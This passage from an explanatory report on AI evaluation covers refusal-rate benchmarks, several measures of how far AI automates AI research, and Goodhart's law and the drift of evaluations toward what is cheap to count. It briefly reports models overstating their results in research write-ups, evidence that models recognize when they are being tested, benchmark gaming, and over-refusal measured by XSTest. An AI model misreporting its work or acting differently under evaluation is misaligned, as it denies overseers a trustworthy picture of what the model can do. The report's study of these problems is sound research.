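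NHTSA warns that companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, that early reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that several reports may describe the same crash. A company with better sensors and more diligent staff could therefore report more crashes than a careless rival with the same safety record.

The company that runs the cars usually has the best data and the strongest interest in the result. Waymo's researchers, for example, compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers, using mileage records that public crash databases don't contain. Lin and colleagues don't dismiss such studies, but they ask that operators disclose their methods and that outsiders repeat the analysis where they can. They also propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before interpreting the data, stating the claim, the outcome, the exposure,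 the conditions and the source of the data. Nobody has yet shown that this leads to better conclusions.

Even a record with no fatal crashes may be too short to show that a driverless fleet is safer than human drivers. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one before its operator could be 95% confident that the fleet's rate was lower. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 93% chance of driving 7.14 million miles without a fatal crash.

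The same questions apply to a chatbot company that reports half as many harmful conversations as last year. It may have made its model safer, lost users, or switched to a detection tool that misses more. But incident reports can help find faults even without a denominator. One well-documented crash can reveal a defect that engineers need to fix, however many miles the fleet has driven.

### What simple counts do well

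Despite these problems, a plain refusal rate is useful for detecting changes in a model. Suppose a developer gives its model the same 2,000 dangerous requests before and after an update, and the refusal rate falls from 95% to 92%. The drop is nearly four standard errors, even if the developer treats the two runs as separate samples, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The developer can see that the update may have damaged the model's safeguards without knowing how often people make such requests. It can also see this before release, whereas incidents can only be counted afterwards.

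Simple tests are easy to repeat on many models under the same conditions. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 models through five benchmarks that together cover six kinds of risk, including fraud, harassment and deception.

Outsiders can also check the results. Stanford NLP (2024) hosts each request, answer and score from AIR-Bench's test of Claude 3 Haiku, the model in the calculation above. Anyone who doubts that it refused 80.6% of sexual requests can read its answers. Stanford AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024* page offers item-level results for 66 models. Risk estimates are harder to check because they depend on quantities that may have no public record, such as the number of conversations teenagers have.

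Stanford AIMS lists AIR-Bench as saturated, meaning leading models score too high for the test to separate them. This makes it a poor guide for buyers, but developers can still use it to catch regressions, since a fall from 99% to 90% would be a clear warning.

However, a developer tracking only refusals could mistake excessive caution for progress. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous, like "how do I kill a computer process?", with requests that are unsafe. If an update raises refusals of both, the model has probably become more reluctant to answer in general without getting better at recognizing danger.

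## One goal, many measures: how far AI automates AI research

By late 2026, evaluators had at least eight measures of how much of AI research AI can do. The question matters because AI could greatly speed up its own progress by helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code by one measure and leads 26% of the company's research work by another. When AI agents tried to write whole research papers, experts rejected the papers.

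### Counting the work inside companies

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In June the figure was 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Measuring this share takes very little work because software companies already record every change to their code.

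A company could reach 90% without AI replacing any of the work people used to do. If its engineers write as much code as before and a model adds nine times as much, the model's share is 90%. The share also doesn't show who decided what to build, whether the code was useful or how long people spent checking it. Counts of merged code have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

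These counts are still useful because they cover a whole company's real work rather than artificial tasks, and they show changes within weeks. If AI had written 5% of the code, that would have been strong evidence that it was doing little of the engineering. The eightfold rise may also reflect a real but smaller gain. One research note listed by METR argues that the rise makes it plausible that researchers' productivity more than doubled.

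Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the automation of AI research more directly, using a scale from Epoch AI to rate how much of each piece of work AI does. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share of work Claude led from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. AI collaborated with people or led in more than 90% of the work.

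Anthropic's own models did the rating, which makes the index easy to repeat but could bias it, since model judges can be too lenient, as they were in Im's study. The share also depends on how the raters divide up the work. If Claude leads many small tasks and people lead a few large ones, counting tasks will give a higher share than counting hours.

OpenAI tracks how much its researchers use agents. By August, its research organization was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Both figures measure input, so they rise even when an agent spends all night repeating a failed experiment.

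OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also estimates how often agents succeed on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied widely by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's *time horizon* expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR has experts do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success to the experts' times. One way to write such a curve is

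P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the experts' time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour one. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, measured in human time, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

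The measure is popular because it puts very different models on one scale. Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and more recently about every four. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. At the recent doubling rate, that interval covers about 15 months of progress.

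The interval is so wide because METR has too few long tasks. To find where success falls to 50%, it needs tasks that the model often fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. New tasks are expensive, since timing one expert on a 40-hour task takes a full week of their work.

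A shortage of tasks also makes the result depend more on how METR analyzes the data. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models' horizons were in 2025. The topics of the tasks were public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. One commenter replied that the evidence for rapid growth also includes six years of earlier results and similar trends in other data.

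The horizon applies mainly to the well-specified software and research tasks in METR's set. METR (2026) notes that horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. OpenAI's internal figures suggest that horizons also differ greatly within AI research. If its agents succeed on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on that work is probably about three hours at most, a quarter of METR's estimate for an older model. The comparison is rough because OpenAI judged task length and success differently from METR. METR also found that software repairs can pass automatic tests without being good enough to use.

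### Timing developers with and without AI

METR also measured productivity directly. In a trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

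This measure is closer to what an employer wants to know than a time horizon is, because it includes the time people spend writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes. But the developers were experts on their own code, so AI had less to add, and the models are now far out of date. The trial also didn't measure whether AI lets people attempt work they would otherwise skip.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data on how much AI speeds up developers and explains why METR was changing the experiment. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some left out the tasks for which they especially wanted it. AI tended to help less with the remaining tasks, so the trial probably understated the benefit. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's early estimates suggested a speedup, but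 METR considered them unreliable. If METR chose the tasks itself, developers couldn't leave any out, but the work would be less like their ordinary jobs.

### Choosing experiments

Much of AI research is deciding which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this separately from programming. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code. Each run has up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used to train AI. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results.

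The main result is a *compute multiplier*. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison is demanding because Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the model's average run with the best expert's run on each task. The model's 42 runs cost $282 each, or about $12,000 in total. The experts' runs averaged $9,123, so if each expert made one attempt, the human baseline cost about $219,000.

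In the same experiment, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final score relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023. The two measures can diverge because results often level off as research continues. Suppose an expert scores 95 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that scores 100 after 20 hours is only five points ahead at that stage but twice as efficient.

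TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and it normally provides a quick, accurate score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. An older model's fell by a similar proportion, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so this doesn't show that the models were less inventive than people. The best experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was meaningful. They measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

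### Inventing a method and writing a paper

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

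A single invention is a small sample, and a model that failed to match this one might succeed at another. The test is also hard to reuse, because each new generation of models must be tested on a discovery too recent to be in its training data. Two newer models did better, but the human method was already in their training data, so their results are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

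*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on entire research projects. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

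The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first attempts, but abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

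The agents nevertheless did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a verdict of "reject" alone would not have shown how much the agents had accomplished. The researchers also had to read the logs, which took more than a hundred hours.

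The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Anonymous conference reviewers would avoid these biases, but they often know less about the subject and disagree with one another. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the original software is less likely to have caused them. Still, two questions are too few to show how agents would do on AI research in general.

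### Measuring the pace of progress

Evaluators can also measure whether a company improves its models faster when it uses AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this over 11 weeks, with access to internal data and interviews. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

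METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't see much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

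Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If people did half of a company's work 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed, the company would work only about 1.8 times as fast overall (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

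The wording of the question may also matter. OpenAI asked its researchers what share of their team they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents are worth ten without, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. OpenAI's staff use different models and may have answered casually, but asking people what they would give up probably makes them think harder than asking them for a productivity multiple.

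### Why the answers differ

| Measure | Result | Part of research it samples | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Over 90% | Writing code | Very little |
| Share of work led by Claude | 26% | Everyday research work, rated by Anthropic's models | Probably low, since models do the rating |
| Time horizon | 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 | Well-specified software and research tasks | Experts' time, which grows with task length |
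| Developer trial | 19% slower in early 2025 | Programming on familiar projects | Months of work with paid developers |
| TasteVal | 2.3 times the best experts' efficiency | Choosing and interpreting experiments | About $12,000 for the best model, plus the experts |
| Inventing a training method | 15% and 2% of the human gain | Finding one new idea | Thousands of dollars and a recent discovery |
| Authors' verdicts | 2 and 1 out of 6 | A whole project, except choosing the question | Up to $3,000 of model use per run, plus experts' time |
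| Pace of model improvement | 1.9 times the earlier rate | A company's combined results | 11 weeks for a small team with inside access |

AI research starts with choosing a question and ends with judging whether the answer is good enough. The stages in between are coding, running experiments and analyzing results, where success is easier to define. AI does best on measures of these middle stages. According to OpenAI's own records, agents took on more of the implementation and experiments during 2026 but rarely did high-level planning.

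Some of the differences come from testing different models, but Claude Opus 4.8 was tested on two of the measures. On TasteVal its multiplier was 0.84, close to the best experts. It also wrote both of the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected. In TasteVal it received a fixed problem and a reliable score after each experiment. In the paper-writing test it had to decide what would count as convincing evidence, and the agents made their worst mistakes in that decision.

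Whether this weakness limits AI progress depends on how much progress comes from open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on such research and how much is improving a known score. If most of it is improving a known score, TasteVal is the better guide. METR's result suggests that a company can speed up considerably while its agents remain poor at open-ended research, because people can supply the judgement and leave much of the other work to AI.

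The measures also have different units, so a share of work can't be read directly as a speedup. If AI took over 26% of the work and freed all the time people had spent on it, people would finish the rest in 74% of the original time, a speedup of 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise the AI.

### Choosing a measure for a decision

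Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company will consider the threshold met when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The pace of model improvement is the natural measure for this threshold. Anthropic stated in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

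METR's overall estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, so the evidence fits either view. A company should therefore decide in advance how much uncertainty it will accept. If responding too late is the greater danger, the company could act as soon as a doubling becomes plausible.

The pace of improvement is also a late signal, because a company needs several new models to detect a change, and by then AI may already be contributing much more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The share of work led by Claude could provide an earlier signal despite its flaws, since a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months justifies a closer look. Tests of open-ended research would show whether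 agents are beginning to overcome their main weakness. Staff surveys are less useful. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging such effects.

A forecast needs a measure that works for models released over several years. Time horizon and TasteVal both work, though METR now needs longer tasks. The share of code that AI writes is a poor choice because it can't exceed 100%. If people go from writing 100 of every thousand lines to writing 10, the share rises only from 90% to 99%.

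Forecasters also have to decide which trend to extend. Final scores alone show no acceleration, but when Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing model of AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. Their tasks are smaller and easier to check than frontier research, and the rate could slow if further progress requires new ideas.

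Managers deciding what work to give agents need results for particular tasks, including how long people spend checking the work. The software company assumes that checking takes a quarter as long as the task and that people redo the failures. Under those assumptions, agents with OpenAI's success rates would save 54% of the time spent monitoring training runs and 10% of the time spent launching them, but none of the time spent writing the software that serves models. A company could measure its own checking times and success rates in a few weeks, and would learn more from them about how many people it needs than from the share of code its agents write.

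## How evaluations drift toward what is easy to count

In a 1971 speech to marketing executives, the American opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich described four steps by which organizations lose sight of what they can't count. They first measure whatever is easy to measure, which he considered fine as far as it went. Then they disregard everything else or give it an arbitrary number. Next they presume that what they can't easily measure isn't very important, and finally they say it doesn't exist. He called this the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, who followed the Vietnam War through statistics such as the number of enemy dead. In 1962 Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, reportedly told McNamara that his list of measures needed an "x-factor". McNamara wrote this down. When Lansdale explained that he meant the feelings of ordinary rural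 Vietnamese, McNamara erased it and said it couldn't be measured.

The software company that stopped asking its maintainers has reached the second step. It will reach the third when a new manager assumes that any repair that passes the tests is good. Yankelovich described a mistake in thinking, but evaluators can reach the second step while knowing what they have left out.

### Pressures on the choice of measure

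Cost is the most obvious pressure toward measuring what is easy to count. In the health service's worksheet, a dangerous case read by two doctors costs $100 and a multiple-choice question costs 20 cents, so the service could add 500 questions for the price of one more case. Having to wait for results is another pressure. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that short-term quantities such as clicks and quarterly earnings are much easier to measure than long-term effects.

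Evaluators may also settle for data they already have. Thomas and Uminsky describe how Mullainathan and Obermeyer searched medical records for the factors that best predicted a stroke. Accidental injuries and colonoscopies came out near the top, which makes no medical sense. A stroke appeared in the records only if the patient had seen a doctor, received the right tests and been given the billing code for it, so the model was largely identifying people who use health care a lot.

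People who have to choose between systems want scores they can compare. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser and colleagues observe that regulators want definite thresholds, policymakers want indicators they can interpret, and the public wants clear judgments. Many organizations therefore combine several benchmarks into one score, which hides any trade-off between qualities such as safety and fairness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the scoring criteria and graders the same across a comparison. A program can score the same way indefinitely, whereas a panel of doctors changes from year to year, so the need for comparable results favors automatic scoring even when evaluators can afford human graders. The Network also suggests checking whether others have reported results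 on the same benchmark. This is sensible, but it favors tests already in wide use over better ones that nobody has run.

The Network warns that deciding to automate grading affects what evaluators go on to measure. For example, according to Thomas and Uminsky, at least 22 American states were using software to grade school essays. The software relies mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. It can't assess creativity, and it gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish with enough sophisticated words.

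Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford, sees something similar in tests of mathematical ability. He said in the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that technology companies tend to focus on results they can measure automatically, and often recast research questions into forms that current technology can answer. He and ten other mathematicians set up First Proof, which gave AI systems ten problems from the organizers' unpublished research and had experts compare the proofs. His remark is one expert's impression from February 2026, and AI companies have since taken on much harder problems. But First Proof shows how expert grading can limit the size of a test, since ten problems is very few.

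Official advice has also drifted toward what is easy to count. The Network's first guide of this kind covers automated evaluation, partly because new evaluators will probably start there. It leaves uplift studies, expert assessment and open-world evaluations to other documents.

The evidence on professional rewards is less direct. AI companies have sometimes paid mathematicians about $5,000 for a benchmark problem, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), and some mathematicians call the problems companies use "contrived" or "restrictive". A researcher who wants others to adopt a new benchmark has good reason to make it cheap to run. A developer gains publicity from leading a table of scores only if rivals have taken the same test. None of this shows how much these rewards influence what researchers build.

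Rules add to the pressure because a legal duty or a release decision needs a defined point at which it applies. Gasser and colleagues describe how the EU's AI Act turns complex judgements about harm into categories such as "high-risk", and they accept that regulators could hardly manage the problem otherwise. But once a rule refers to a particular number, companies have a reason to produce that number every year and no similar reason to keep paying for evidence the rule leaves out.

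### Drift and Goodhart's law

These pressures act on the people who choose a measure, so an evaluation can drift even if the model hasn't changed and its developer has never heard of the evaluation. Goodhart's law, by contrast, is about people aiming at a measure that stays the same.

Thomas and Uminsky summarize Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four ways this can go wrong, which also apply to the health assistant. In *regressional* Goodhart, a high score partly reflects luck or an unrelated skill. Suppose half the variation in the assistants' quiz scores comes from the ability to give safe advice and half from exam technique. If an assistant scores ten points above average, then on average only five of those points would come from the ability to give safe advice. The service would overestimate the winner even though nobody had tried to influence the test.

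In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at very high ones. Assistants that refuse more forbidden requests may be safer up to a point, but one that refuses everything is useless. In *causal* Goodhart, two things go together without one causing the other. Better assistants may happen to write longer answers, but making an answer longer won't make it better. *Adversarial* Goodhart is what most people mean by gaming, as when a vendor obtains the quiz questions and trains its assistant on them.

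In the 2000s, some English hospitals gamed their targets for waiting times in emergency departments. They cancelled operations to free up staff, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but when researchers surveyed patients, only 69% said they had been seen that quickly.

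AI developers face this problem especially directly, because training a model means adjusting it to improve a numerical score. They can also contaminate a test by accident. Gasser and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that several standard benchmarks had got into the training data. A developer that removes test questions from its training data could look worse than a rival that doesn't. Thomas and Uminsky describe a similar problem in American schools, where teachers risked being fired when their pupils' scores seemed to fall, because other teachers had inflated the earlier scores by cheating.

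New, secret questions can fix a test that developers have gamed, but not an evaluation that has drifted, because they still don't provide the missing evidence. Drift also makes gaming easier, because a vendor can run 20-cent questions thousands of times while it adjusts its assistant, but it can't ask two emergency doctors to read a million answers.

### The health assistant after three budget cuts

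The health service repeats its tests every year. It has to pay for new cases each time because it shows the old ones to the vendors so they can correct mistakes. Before the second year, the service cuts the budget by nearly half, so the director drops the trial with members of the public, which costs the most relative to its weight. Before the third, the helpline needs its clinicians back, so the director drops the referral cases. Before the fourth, emergency departments can no longer spare their doctors, so the director drops the dangerous cases and the rule that an assistant must catch more than 95% of them.

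Each year the director also adds multiple-choice questions so that the annual report can show a larger test. In the table, assistants A and B keep their first-year scores, and the service scales up the remaining weights to total 100%. All the figures are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure dropped | None | Users' understanding | Proper referral | Missed dangers |
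| Cost | $53,300 | $29,500 | $21,100 | $2,100 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| All test items | 2,240 | 3,000 | 5,700 | 10,500 |
| **Original weight still covered** | **100%** | **80%** | **55%** | **20%** |
| Assistant A's total | 88.2 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 98.5 |
| Assistant B's total | 87.6 | 89.9 | 93.5 | 85.8 |

For three years only B meets the minimum standard for missed dangers, so the service keeps B. In the fourth year nobody measures missed dangers, and A wins by nearly 13 points although it still overlooks one dangerous case in five. The vendors did nothing wrong, and the director kept the most important measure for as long as possible.

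The additional questions did make the score more precise. For an assistant that answers 90% of the questions correctly, going from 1,000 questions to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.3. But that score carries only 15% of the weight. The $1,800 spent on the additional questions would have paid for 18 dangerous cases, or about 12 hours of doctors' time. Eighteen cases are far too few to show that an assistant catches more than 95% of dangers. Still, A would have had a 90% chance of missing at least two of them, compared with 5% for B, so even this small test would probably have revealed A's problem with dangerous cases.

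Scaling up the weights hides how much the service no longer knows. Without the scaling, A would have 19.7 of the 20 points still measured, and its total on the original scale could be anything from 19.7 to 99.7. B's could be anything from about 17 to 97. The medical director would see from those ranges that she can no longer use the tests to determine which assistant is better.

### Signs that an outsider could notice

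A patient group with access only to the service's annual reports could look for several signs of drift:

- The number of test items rises while the number of people judging the answers falls.
- The score keeps its name although the list of measures behind it has changed.
- The weights still add up to 100%, but the report gives no total under the old weights.
- A minimum that an assistant once had to meet has disappeared.
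- The service describes its aim in words closer to the test, such as "health knowledge" where it used to write "safe next steps".
- Results that once took weeks now come out within hours of a new version.

The group could calculate the 20% coverage itself, but only because the service published its worksheet in the first year.

Gasser and colleagues suggest other signs, mainly useful for detecting when a fixed measure has stopped working. Scores may suddenly approach the maximum, the leading systems may score about the same, scores may rise while real-world results don't improve, or test material may turn up in training data.

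Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. Evaluators may drop a measure because they found a flaw in it, and the leading systems may get similar scores because they are all good at the task. An outsider who notices one of these signs still has a reason to ask the evaluators what changed.

### The measurement trap

Gasser and colleagues think the problem extends beyond individual tests. The people who build and evaluate AI systems work under the same competitive pressures, they argue, so no measure stays independent of the systems for long. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognized an emissions test and changed the car's performance during it. AI models might behave differently during tests without anyone instructing them to, and there is evidence that leading models can recognize when they are being evaluated.

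They propose three principles for oversight. First, evaluators should regularly ask whether their categories still make sense. A company that judges its platform by user engagement might find that the system has learned to promote angry political arguments. Engagement would look excellent, so the company would need a review involving independent researchers and users to ask who is being harmed. Second, evaluators should keep several measures that limit one another instead of merging them. For example, an employer might check hiring software for accuracy, for equal selection rates across groups, and for stability with different applicants. Third, evaluators should treat a failing measure as information about how developers respond to tests, not just as something to replace.

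They go too far when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is taking place and adapt immediately. Running a test doesn't normally change a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Developers change the weights in later training, and they can adapt a model to a test only if they know something about the test or its results. Private tests and independent evaluators could therefore slow the process down. Keeping several measures would not have been enough to save the health service, which began with five, because someone has to keep paying for the expensive ones.

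A NIST report from March 2026 found that testing before release still gets far more resources and attention than monitoring afterwards, and that methods and even common terms for monitoring remain undeveloped. Without better monitoring, evaluators have little chance of finding out whether their tests still predict how systems behave in use.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

Mathematicians have recently argued in public about one proxy, the use of great mathematical problems as benchmarks for AI. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The work took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics,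 published a declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", arguing that AI companies were harming the field by using its problems this way.

The signatories call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the Romanian version printed in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, they say the proxy used to work because people could solve a famous problem only by finding new ideas, which other mathematicians then studied, discussed and simplified over years. But AI companies often rush to announce solutions. In passages quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, they complain that this leaves no time to write the work up properly, isolate the new methods or credit earlier research.

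In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is close to causal Goodhart. Human understanding used to produce the solutions, and AI can now produce them without it. Mathematicians can also have a computer check a proof step by step, using a language such as Lean, so in some cases correctness has become easy to verify while understanding has not. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* puts its length at roughly 250,000 pages, which would take nearly 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

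The number of problems solved is fairly direct evidence of what an AI company's model can do, but for a mathematician who cares about what people understand, it is a proxy that has recently become much worse. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers after running a model on about 4,000 open problems. The blog post *Slopocalypse* accuses the company of exploiting the proxy to collect the credit that mathematicians give for solutions. The Nautilus article, by a mathematician with 45 years' experience, partly blames the profession, which it says came to attach more prestige to solutions and proofs than to understanding over the past century. If this is right, mathematicians adopted the proxy long before AI companies used it.

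Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but declined to sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He failed, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later. This supports the signatories' point that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. He disagrees with them about the goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, but Gowers is among those who seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, so for them solving problems is not a proxy for understanding.

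Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, doubts that understanding has a fixed meaning. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points to the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians accepted even though its proof runs to thousands of pages and no individual can fully absorb it. This example weakens any definition of understanding that requires one person to grasp the whole argument. It answers the complaint about hurried announcements less well, because the mathematicians who wrote the proof spent decades explaining their parts to one another.

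Terence Tao, one of the signatories, made a narrower objection in an October lecture. He called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" harmful to mathematics, according to The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Someone could accept that and still count solved problems, as long as they also looked for evidence of understanding. They could check how many mathematicians can explain a proof, how much shorter others have made it, or whether its methods have helped with different problems, though each of these would take years to observe.

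### The case for counting

McNamara's treatment of the "x-factor" is also a reason to measure more. Opinion polls were already common in 1962. Interviewing villagers in a war zone would have been difficult, and many would have been afraid to answer honestly, but he would have learned more from even a rough survey than from no survey. Researchers have since found ways to measure other qualities that seemed too vague to count. TasteVal, for example, measures how well a model chooses its next experiment, which is part of what scientists call taste.

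Counts can also show confident people that they are wrong. The experienced developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster, and only the timings showed that it had slowed them down. In the English hospitals, a second count, the survey of patients, showed that the first was misleading. Without numbers, officials and experts have more freedom to reach the conclusion they prefer, and outsiders have less to check.

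Expert opinion can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the Fields medallist Martin Hairer told a worried student that he believed mathematics was "quite safe", as The Indian Express reported. Seven months later, AI had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Hairer's reason was that he had not seen a model produce a genuinely new idea. A list of problems AI has solved can't refute that, but it was a clear, early sign that mathematicians' work was about to change.

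A shared scale also lets people follow progress over many years, as METR's time horizon does for models released since 2019. Thomas and Uminsky criticize metrics but want to keep them, because metrics help people test ideas instead of relying on hunches. They recommend using several metrics and combining them with first-hand accounts from the people affected.

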